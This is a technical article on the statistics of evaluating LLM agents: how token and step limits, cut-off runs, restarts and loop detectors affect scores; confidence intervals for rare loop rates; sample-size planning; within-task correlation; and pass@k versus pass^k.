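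*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how steeply the success rate is still rising at the end of the budget. It divides the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase. It calls growth weak if that gain is below one percentage point, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. With 200 runs, a single late success adds 0.5 points, so a small set of practice runs can't measure the end of the curve this precisely.

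Reading results for smaller limits off the curve assumes the agent would have acted the same way under them. This is plausible if the agent doesn't know its limit, but an agent that sees a countdown may hurry or submit early. A few runs at the chosen limit will show whether the prediction holds. A curve can also go flat because of another restriction, such as a cap on turns.

### What longer runs and larger budgets show

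Failed runs in the joint testing exercise averaged 133 messages, against 28 for successful ones, and typically took 3 to 15 times as long. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because a successful run ends when the agent finds the answer, while a failed one continues until the agent quits or reaches the limit. Raising the limit can therefore make failed runs longer without any change in the agent, so a long run is weak evidence that the agent is stuck.

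Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench, the harder set of problems. Model F did so in 19%, mostly because it gave up earlier. When Seah and colleagues doubled the limit to 5 million tokens, Model E solved almost no additional tasks. Both models had reached the point of diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Seah and colleagues recommend measuring a comparable model's success at several limits before the main test and setting the limit past the point of diminishing returns.

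That point depends on the model and the tasks. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, looked at ten models on 71 other capture-the-flag problems with a limit of 50 million tokens. By their measure, all ten were still improving at the limit. They also ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five other tests, with much larger budgets than usual:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
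|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains mean different things. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. On Terminal-Bench, the budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the end. The FrontierMath figure comes from just 12 problems.

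The gain on Humanity's Last Exam also reflects the extra guesses that a larger budget allowed, not only longer thinking. Models could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as solved if any of them was right. The gain was 15.5 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when it didn't.

The harness ended a run early if another language model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent. With feedback, this happened in 46% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 21% on Terminal-Bench. In those runs, the model kept submitting essentially the same answer after feedback that it was wrong. Only 4% and 13% of runs, respectively, used up their tokens. Without feedback, the rule ended 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam, but this doesn't measure how often models loop, because a model with the right answer can sensibly submit it again.

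### Estimating how cut-off runs would have ended

The most direct method is to let some cut-off runs continue. Suppose 40 of 1,000 runs reach a 400-step limit without succeeding. The evaluator picks 20 of them at random, restores their saved states and allows another 800 steps. If three succeed, about six of the 40 would probably have succeeded with the extra steps, which raises the estimated success rate by 0.6 percentage points. Picking the most promising runs would make this estimate too high. The agent shouldn't see any message about the old limit, since that could prompt it to change its approach.

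Survival analysis can give an estimate without new runs if some of the existing ones had a longer limit. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so their survival times are unknown. It treats a cut-off run as unfinished and uses the runs that had more time to estimate what would have happened next. In this invented example, 60 runs had a limit of 100 steps and 40 had a limit of 300:

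| Steps | Running at the start | Succeed | Submit a wrong answer | Reach their limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 100 | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| 51–100 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 101–300 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

For each row, the evaluator multiplies the estimated share of runs that get that far by the fraction of them that succeed:

- **Steps 1–50:** 100% × 76/100 = 76%. Another 4% submit wrong answers, which leaves 20% running.
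- **Steps 51–100:** 20% × 6/20 = 6%. Another 2% submit wrong answers, which leaves 12%.
- **Steps 101–300:** 12% × 2/5 = 4.8%, which leaves 7.2%.

The estimated success rate within 300 steps is 76 + 6 + 4.8 = 86.8%. Counting all ten cut-off runs as failures would give 84%, and dropping them would give 93.3% (84/90). The estimate is rough because the last row contains only five runs, and it can't show whether the remaining 7.2% would ever finish. If all 100 runs had the same limit, the method couldn't estimate what happens after that limit.

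Wrong answers need their own column because a run that has submitted one can no longer succeed. Statisticians call success and wrong submission competing risks. Counting the six wrong answers as cut-off runs would raise the estimate to about 90%. When a run can finish in only one way, the same calculation gives the Kaplan–Meier curve, which *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses to compare how long agents keep going before they end a 20-step episode.

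This assumes that the runs with the shorter limit would have continued like the others. If the evaluator gave the longer limit to easier tasks, the estimate will be too high. The assumption also fails when the reason for stopping a run depends on how well it was going. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, accept treating an outcome as unknown when a fixed budget ends the run, but not when a monitor stops an unpromising run or the agent's malformed output causes a crash.

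The analysis of 500 runs on WebShop, a simulated online store, excluded 192 that ended because the software couldn't read the agent's output. Of the remaining 308 runs, 145 reached the step limit. Those runs averaged 30 steps, compared with 9.9 for completed runs, which suggests that their tasks were harder. Analyzing only completed runs would have left out nearly half of the 308.

If the limit is in tokens but the analysis counts steps, a run with long outputs reaches its limit after fewer steps. This is a problem because long outputs may themselves be a sign of trouble. Measuring progress in the same unit as the limit avoids it.

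### The arithmetic of restarting

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 steps in nine attempts out of ten and loops until the limit in the tenth. With a limit of 300 steps, an attempt takes 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 300 = 57 steps on average, and more than half of those are in loops. With a limit of 60, the average falls to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 60 = 33 steps. If the scaffold restarts the task after each failure, a success under the 60-step limit takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 attempts on average, or about 37 steps.

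This works only if loops strike at random. If one task in ten always makes the agent loop, restarting gains nothing:

| Rule | Loops strike at random | One task in ten always loops |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt of up to 300 steps | 90% success, 57 steps | 90% success, 57 steps |
| One attempt of up to 60 steps | 90% success, 33 steps | 90% success, 33 steps |
| Up to five attempts of 60 steps | 99.999% success, 37 steps | 90% success, 57 steps |

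If an agent always loops on a task, stopping it early saves steps, but restarting it uses them up again. One run per task can't show whether an agent always fails the same 10% of tasks or fails each task 10% of the time, because both give a 90% success rate. The evaluator needs to run each task several times to tell them apart. In the joint exercise, Model F had both successes and failures on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks and Model E on 39, so many of their failures weren't inevitable. However, an agent that sometimes succeeds on a task may still fail it 90% of the time, and then it may need many restarts.

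The example also assumes that every success takes exactly 30 steps. If some tasks always need 70, a 60-step limit makes them impossible however often the agent restarts. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give a general formula. Let F(t) be the chance that a new attempt succeeds within t steps. If the total budget allows q full attempts of c steps and a last one of r steps, and attempts are independent, then

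chance of success = 1 − (1 − F(c))^q × (1 − F(r)).

In the example, F(60) = 0.9, q = 5 and r = 0, which gives 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%.

Jain and Vedam also prove that no restart limit is best for every agent. If an agent always finishes one step after the limit, restarting reduces its success rate from 100% to zero. If it either finishes exactly at the limit or never finishes, restarting helps whenever the budget allows at least two full attempts. Restarting helps only when a new attempt is more likely than the current one to succeed in the remaining steps, and the evaluator can't determine this without a success curve for the agent.

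Computer scientists have long studied this problem for algorithms with random running times. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) describes two results by Luby and colleagues. If the distribution of running times is known, restarting after a fixed number of steps is optimal. If it isn't, a schedule of slowly increasing limits is slower than the optimum by only a logarithmic factor. In *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007), restarting the training of a small neural network after 418 passes through the data cut the expected training time by 40%. These results concern algorithms that can keep restarting until they succeed, so they don't guarantee that restarts will help an agent with a small budget.

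The evidence on restarting agents is mixed. Jain and Vedam analyzed 130 runs of a coding agent on issues in SymPy, a mathematics library, with 30 model calls per run. For one model, restarting after 16 calls raised the estimated success rate by 2.3 percentage points, but the whole gain came from a single failed run. For another model, restarting lowered the rate by 42.3 points because runs still unfinished at that point often went on to succeed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared restart rules on 47 recorded runs. Restarting every run at step 10 threw away some that would have succeeded, while waiting until step 50 was too late.

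McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed token budget into ten short runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Terminal-Bench, this raised the average solve rate from 65.7% to 72.0%, although Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. The short runs did better only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens, so each attempt still needs enough tokens to do the task.

A stretch without progress is a weaker reason to restart than a clear loop. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from AutoLab and FrontierSWE, two sets of long engineering tasks that score work as the agent submits it. Agents that had gone a while without improving were less likely to improve soon, but when they did improve, the gain was no smaller. Restarting them did no better than simpler rules that used the same working time. Restarting agents that had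 quit early added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE, because it used their remaining time.

### When a restart rule belongs in the test

If a company plans to ship an agent with a loop detector and automatic restarts, it should test the agent with both. To measure how often the model loops, the evaluator should leave them out, because they hide the behavior. In the example with random loops, the system succeeds almost every time even though the model loops in one attempt out of ten. The 99.999% should therefore be labeled as a score for the whole system, and it isn't comparable with another model's score from single attempts.

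The restart rule may use only information that will be available in real use, such as repeated calls or the number of steps. If the harness restarts the agent whenever the grader reports a failure, it is using the answer key, and the resulting score is pass@k. The product can match that score only if it can check its own work as well as the grader does.

The arithmetic also assumes that a restart returns everything to its original state. A scaffold can restore a code repository, but it can't unsend an email to a supplier. Some systems deliberately keep part of the earlier attempt. The controller in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) starts a fresh attempt when it predicts failure and offers the agent its earlier code changes as an optional patch. Such a system needs its own test, because the old changes may help the new attempt or lead it into the same mistake.

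An accurate detector can still make a system worse if restarts rarely succeed. Suppose an agent would fail in 50 of 100 runs, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of both the failures and the successes. The system stops and restarts 45 runs that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded. If none of the 50 restarts succeeds, the system loses 5 successes. If 80% of them succeed, it gains 40 and loses 5, a net gain of 35. Jain and Vedam find the same range, from −5 to +35 points, for a detector with 90% accuracy.

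Other interventions can also disappoint. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reflect on its mistakes after getting stuck, the share of runs with loops fell by only two points, to 55.3%, and the success rate stayed about the same, at 24.3%. In *BAGEN* (2026), the scaffold stopped an agent when the agent predicted that it couldn't finish. Depending on the model, this saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a failure harms the user.

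The reported cost has to include abandoned attempts and any model calls the detector makes. The report should also list the budget the system was allowed separately from what it used. Zheng and colleagues found that the two models that stopped earliest on AutoLab ranked last by improvement per unit of allowed time but first and second per unit of time worked. Restarting them after they quit fits within the same allowance but costs more.

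Many published results omit basic limits. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including papers, system cards and leaderboards, and found no token limit in 69% of them and no number of runs per task in 56%. A useful report on the agent with random loops would give both the 90% success rate of first attempts and the system's 99.999%. It would also include the limits of 60 steps per attempt and 300 per task, the average of 37 steps used per task, and the share of tasks that needed a restart (one in ten).

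## Estimating how often a rare failure happens

An agent that gets stuck in 2% of its runs will get stuck twice in 100 runs on average. But in any one set of 100 runs, it has a 13% chance of never getting stuck and a 5% chance of getting stuck at least five times, so two careful evaluators could report 0% and 5% for the same agent. A confidence interval turns the count into a range of plausible rates. The interval accounts only for chance, so the evaluator has to first deal with detector errors and cut-off runs.

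### No loops in 100 runs

Suppose an agent completes 100 independent runs without getting stuck. If p is the true probability that a run gets stuck, the probability of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That is 37% for a rate of 1% and 13% for a rate of 2%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%.

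Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives 100 log(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, 100p ≈ 3. More generally, if an agent completes a large number of runs n without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule well known in medicine with a 1983 paper on what can be concluded from a record without complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on how many patients each series included.

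Even a correctly calculated 95% upper bound is too low up to 5% of the time. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a scheduler that chose steps at random had a known success probability of 1 in 70, or 1.43%, but never succeeded in 256 attempts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.17%, which is below the true probability. Such a scheduler would fail 256 times in a row 2.5% of the time. Software often reports a two-sided interval instead, which allows a 2.5% error at each end. Its upper limit for 100 runs without a failure is 3.6%.

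The rule also needs the number of independent runs, which published results don't always provide. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in AI developers' reports. One result came from repeated runs of a single task, and another was a count of tasks that the model had attempted 30 times each. Neither count can be used directly in the formula. A "0%" without a denominator is even less useful, because it could be 2 in 500, rounded down.

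Earlier evidence can narrow the range. Suppose the agent's previous version got stuck in 2% of runs, and the evaluator gives this history the weight of one loop in 50 runs. In Bayesian statistics, a Beta(1, 49) distribution can represent this belief, and 100 clean runs update it to Beta(1, 149). The expected rate is then 1/150, or about 0.7%, and the upper bound is 2.0%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend using such prior information because no starting assumption is neutral when no failures have been observed. Two common choices meant to express ignorance, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5), give upper bounds of 2.9% and 1.9% for the same 100 runs without a loop. But a new model can loop for new reasons, so I'd treat the bound calculated without the history as the main result.

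 Anyone who does use the history should report both bounds.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as the best estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her probability of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the expected rate, so the cautious figure for the test understated her risk. An evaluator who wants to know how many loops to expect should use the expected rate and keep the upper bound for estimating the worst plausible case.

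### Three loops in 100 runs

Three loops in 100 runs give an estimated rate of 3%, with an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 0.6%, the probability of seeing three or more loops would be 2.5%, and if it were 8.5%, the probability of seeing three or fewer would also be 2.5%. The result is therefore consistent with an agent that gets stuck anywhere from about once in 160 runs to about once in 12.

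The usual textbook formula relies on the normal distribution and gives a different answer:

3% ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 100) = 3% ± 3.3 points, or −0.3% to 6.3%.

A negative rate is impossible, and the upper limit is too low. An agent with a true rate of 7% would produce three or fewer loops in about 7% of such tests. The formula fails because it assumes a symmetric distribution. Small counts are lopsided because they can't fall below zero but can be much higher than expected. The formula also calculates the width from the observed rate, so an unusually low count produces an unusually narrow interval, and a count of zero produces an interval with no width at all.

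| Method | 0 loops in 100 | 3 loops in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.3% to 6.3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 3.6% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| Bayesian, Beta(1, 1) prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 1.1% to 8.4% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared these methods on simulated data with known success rates. With 100 observations, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, averaged over true rates from 0% to 100%. If the true rate is 2%, the normal approximation's interval from 100 runs contains it only 87% of the time, mostly because 13% of such tests find no loops. The paper recommends the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary.

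*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions. When loops are rare, many runs aren't enough, because the approximation also needs enough observed loops. For example, three loops in 1,000 runs give a 95% confidence interval with a lower limit slightly below zero.

Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs, doesn't solve the problem either. If no run contains a loop, no resample will, and *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the interval then collapses to exactly zero.

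### Planning the number of runs

If an agent gets stuck in a loop on 2% of runs, an evaluator needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loop. The chance of seeing none in n runs is 0.98^n, which falls to 5% when n = log 0.05 / log 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

| True rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one loop |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

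These numbers are enough to find a loop to study, but not to measure the rate precisely. An agent that loops in 2% of runs produces about three loops in 149 runs, so the interval around the estimated rate is wide.

Comparing two models takes many more runs. Suppose one gets stuck in 2% of runs and the other in 4%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equal. The standard formula for the number of runs per model is

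n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

The first bracket reflects the chosen error rates, the second adds the variances of single runs from the two models, and the denominator is the squared difference between their loop rates. With 1,140 runs each, the evaluator should see about 23 loops from one model and 46 from the other. With only 100 runs each, the worse model would loop no more often than the better one in about a quarter of such comparisons. Larger differences take far fewer runs to detect, and telling 2% from 10% takes about 135 per model.

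Small differences in success rates also take many runs to measure. In the 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores from single passes over the 500 software issues had a median standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. They calculate that with this much noise, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine passes per agent, or 4,500 runs, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 passes, or 18,000 runs. A lead of two or three points from a single pass may therefore be due to chance.

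Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove this variation. For Qwen3-32B with one scaffold, the standard deviation was 0.7 points at temperature 0.6 and 1.2 at temperature 0. With ten passes at each setting, the increase could be chance, but there was no sign that temperature 0 made the scores more stable.

### When to stop, and which runs to count

These calculations assume that the evaluator chose the number of runs in advance. Stopping at the first loop makes the agent look worse than it is. Suppose the true rate is 2%, and the evaluator stops at the first loop and estimates the rate as one divided by the number of runs. Over many such tests, the estimates average 8%, because early loops produce very high estimates. Half of the tests stop within 35 runs and report at least 2.9%.

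A test that stops at the first loop can still give a valid interval if the analysis accounts for the stopping rule. If the first loop occurs in run 20, the simple estimate of the loop rate is 5%, but the 95% interval is 0.1% to 17.6%, so the evaluator still knows little about the true rate.

Stopping after a good result causes the opposite error. An agent that loops in 2% of runs has a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without a loop. If the evaluator treats a bad batch as a false start and tries again, up to three batches in total, the chance of getting a clean one rises to 74%. Reporting only a clean batch that followed a bad one would imply an upper bound of 6% on the loop rate based on 50 runs, when the evaluator had run 100 or 150 and seen loops.

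The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. Evaluators who need to check results along the way can use confidence sequences, which are wider than ordinary intervals but remain valid no matter when the test stops. *Scoring What Matters* keeps the two kinds of interval separate for this reason.

The runs that first drew attention to a problem also give a biased estimate of how often it happens. Suppose 100 teams each run the same agent ten times, and the agent gets stuck in a loop in 2% of runs on average. About 18 teams see at least one loop, and they are the ones likely to investigate. Their average estimate is 10.9%, more than five times the true rate. The other 82 teams see no loops and probably don't write about their results.

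An evaluator who notices one loop in ten runs should therefore use those runs to define the problem and collect new runs to estimate the rate. If 200 new runs contain three loops, the estimate is 1.5%, with an exact interval of 0.3% to 4.3%. Adding the original ten would raise the estimate to 1.9% (4/210). The new runs should also cover the full set of tasks. Repeating only the task that produced the first loop would measure the rate only on that task, which is probably higher than the average across all tasks.

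### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Ten runs each on 50 tasks give 500 runs, but usually much less information than 500 independent runs. If an agent gets stuck on a task once, it's often more likely to get stuck on the same task again. The within-task correlation measures this tendency. It is 0 if knowing the task says nothing about the chance of a loop, and 1 if each task either always or never produces one. For m runs per task and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent runs is

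total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, the effective number of runs is 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 500 / 3.7 ≈ 135. If ten of the 500 runs looped, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a Wilson interval of 0.6% to 6.0% based on 135 effective runs. Treating all 500 runs as independent would give a narrower interval of 1.1% to 3.6%.

Spreading the same 500 runs over more tasks helps a lot:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Effective independent runs if ρ = 0.3 |
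|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 135 |
| 100 | 5 | 227 |
| 250 | 2 | 385 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |

More repeats on the original 50 tasks help much less. Even 100 runs per task, or 5,000 in total, give only as much information as 163 independent runs, and the limit for any number of repeats is 50/0.3, or about 167. With ten runs per task, comparing rates of 2% and 4% would need about 4,200 runs per model instead of 1,140. Running both models on the same tasks can lower that number if they tend to have trouble with the same ones, because the comparison then cancels out some of the differences between tasks.

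If the 500 runs contain no loops, the evaluator can't estimate the correlation from them. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% for 500 independent runs and 2.2% for 135. Using only one run from each task gives 50 independent clean runs and an upper bound of 5.8%, which holds for any correlation.

The value of 0.3 is only an example, and real correlations can be higher. Results from Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the within-task correlation for success. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the 500 issues with one scaffold, and its score varied between passes with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If every result were an independent draw at that rate, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points. The observed value is smaller because every pass used the same issues, many of which the agent nearly always or nearly never solved. The squared ratio, (1.0/2.1)², is about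 0.23, so the correlation is about 1 − 0.23 = 0.77. The same calculation gives about 0.5 with the other scaffold. The correlation for loops may be higher or lower than for success.

Evidence from robotics also suggests that repeats can be redundant. In *LEAF* (2026), a second fresh agent attempting a failed task instance had the same outcome as the first in 90% of 60 pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% of 72 pairs for Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, high agreement doesn't by itself show that outcomes are correlated, because two independent attempts that each had a 95% chance of success would agree 90.5% of the time.

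Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of related results directly from the data. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. The following example shows how the method works for loops. In both cases, the agent loops in ten of 500 runs, with ten runs on each of 50 tasks:

| | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
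|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks produce one loop each | 0.63 points | 0.57 points |
| One task produces all ten loops | 0.63 points | 1.98 points |

The method squares the difference between each task's loop count and the 0.2 expected from the average rate, then adds up the squares. A task with ten loops contributes 9.8² ≈ 96, while ten tasks with one loop each contribute only 10 × 0.8² = 6.4. The clustered error is the square root of the sum over all tasks, divided by 500. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on this method were also too narrow in small samples, so it is useful for judging how serious the clustering is but not for calculating a reliable interval for rare loops.

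Repeated runs of a task are still useful when new tasks take a lot of work to write, and they are the only way to find out whether a loop recurs on a particular task. They also matter more when the tasks being tested are the only ones of interest. If a company uses an agent for exactly 50 workflows and wants the average failure rate across them, running each workflow ten times can measure that average well.

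Lowering the temperature to make repeated runs agree is a mistake. Miller shows that this can turn moderate differences between tasks into extreme ones. A task that causes a loop in 30% of runs at a normal temperature might cause one in nearly all runs, or nearly none, at temperature 0. Repeating the task would then add almost no information, and the estimated rate could differ from the rate at the temperature users will run.

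### A few bad tasks or a low rate everywhere

An average rate of 2% could mean that every task has a 2% chance of causing a loop, or that a few tasks cause most of the loops. A beta-binomial model can represent both cases. It assumes that each task has its own loop probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and that the runs of a task are independent given that probability. Its two parameters set the average rate and how much the tasks differ. It is a simple hierarchical model, meaning that it estimates each task's loop probability together with the distribution those probabilities come from.

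For 50 tasks with ten runs each and an average rate of 2%, the two possibilities predict different patterns:

| Loops in a task's ten runs | Expected tasks if every task has a 2% rate | Expected tasks if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.9 | 45.8 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 or more | 0.04 | 1.4 |

Both columns have an expected total of ten loops. If the loops are spread over nine tasks, the rate is probably low on every task. If one task has five loops, a uniform rate is very unlikely, and that task may be broken.

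The model also gives more sensible estimates for individual tasks. If one task loops in three of ten runs and another loops in none of ten, their observed rates are 30% and 0%. With an average rate of 2% and a correlation of 0.3, the model estimates 25% and 0.4%. It moves both toward the average because ten runs are weak evidence about any one task. This helps when choosing tasks for further testing, since the worst observed rates are partly due to bad luck.

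In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the average or the correlation. Bowyer and colleagues draw many possible pairs of values, weight each pair by how well it predicts the observed counts, and compute the interval from the weighted values. In their simulations of clustered data, only this method's intervals contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. But they used a uniform prior, which treats an average rate of 80% as being as likely as one of 2%. When the evaluator has observed few loops, the interval can depend on the prior, so they should check whether a more realistic one changes it much.

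### Forecasting loops that the test is too small to show

A product may handle a million tasks after being tested on only a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict failures at the larger scale. The method estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behavior, even if the behavior never appears during testing. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probabilities in a larger set of prompts.

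The method transforms each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, this score tends to rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose an evaluator has estimated loop probabilities for 1,000 tasks. The riskiest 1% of tasks have a probability of at least 1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 5%. The corresponding scores are −1.53 and −1.10, a rise of 0.43. Two more rises of 0.43 give −0.24, which converts back to a probability of 28%. The forecast for 100,000 tasks is therefore that the worst one will cause a loop in about 28% of its runs. (Jones and colleagues fit a line to ten points instead of using two.)

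The main tests of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem, but not to distinguish a 2% rate from a 4% one.

Applying the method to loops would be expensive. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model, without sampling. A loop can take many forms over many steps, so an evaluator would have to run each task hundreds of times to measure a probability of around 1%. They did test repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In three quarters of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. But the test used at least 100 short responses to each of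 10,000 prompts, and a million agent runs would usually be too expensive.

The forecasts also depend on future prompts resembling the tested ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the forecasts will tend to be too low if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. It proposes training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast, but such training can't reveal an input that nobody thought to include in the test.

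Other methods make rare failures more common during testing, then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a modified model that produces harmful output more often, then weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. For example, if a modified agent loops in 20% of runs, and each looping transcript is 50 times less likely from the original agent, the original agent's rate is 0.4%. With real transcripts, the weights would vary widely, especially for long transcripts, and a few transcripts could dominate the estimate.

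*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies repetition directly. Its RareTrap method sends a model random prompts and scores how repetitive each response is. It keeps the prompts with the most repetitive responses, makes small changes to them, and raises the threshold step by step. If 10% of prompts pass the first threshold, 10% of the next set pass the second, and 20% of the final set produce severe repetition, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%. Each step measures a fairly common event, so the method needs far fewer responses than direct sampling. The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 responses.

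Eshra and colleagues found severe repetition or excessively long output in all 12 models they tested, but the probabilities varied a lot with how they generated the prompts. They built RareTrap's prompts from randomly selected tokens, which look little like ordinary requests, and they say the results don't estimate how often users will see the behavior. The method can compare models on the same artificial prompts, but an evaluator still needs runs on realistic tasks to estimate how often an agent gets stuck in practice.

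## Reporting results that split into successes and stuck runs

Restarting helps an agent that fails 10% of its runs at random, but not one that always fails the same 10% of tasks. Once every task has several runs, two measures show the difference: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k do.

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A has a 90% chance of passing each task. Agent B always passes nine of the tasks and never passes the tenth.

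| | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Agent A passes a task eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and fails it eight times in a row with probability 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. Agent B's results don't change with the number of attempts. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools that need only one success and pass^k for agents that users expect to work every time. Agent A is therefore better if someone can recognize a failed run and retry it, and Agent B is better if every run has to work.

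Real models with the same average can differ in this way. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which ran each model eight times on each auditing task, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed 44% of single attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 76% of the tasks at least once and 13% all eight times, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 64% at least once and 18% all eight times. A model with a lower average can even be more consistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 28% of single attempts, compared with 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but it passed 18% of the tasks all eight times, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

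A setting can also change how consistently a model succeeds while hardly affecting whether it succeeds at least once in several attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which measures how reliably language models answer, GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass@4 of 97.9% at both low and very high reasoning effort, but its pass^4 was 90.7% at low effort and 97.5% at very high effort.

### Estimating both measures from a few runs

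Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The standard estimates, for any k up to n, are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. (It is zero if there are fewer than k runs to choose from.) The first formula subtracts the share of groups of k runs in which every run failed. The second gives the share of groups in which every run succeeded.

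If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, there are C(10, 8) = 45 possible groups of eight runs. Only nine of these groups leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. Every group contains a success, so the estimate of pass@8 is 100%.

Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power gives 43%, compared with the standard estimate of 20%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut overestimates on average. If the true success rate is 90%, some sets of ten runs will contain ten successes and others eight or fewer. The high results raise the average of the eighth power more than the low results reduce it. Over many such sets, the shortcut averages 55%, while the standard estimate averages the correct 43%.

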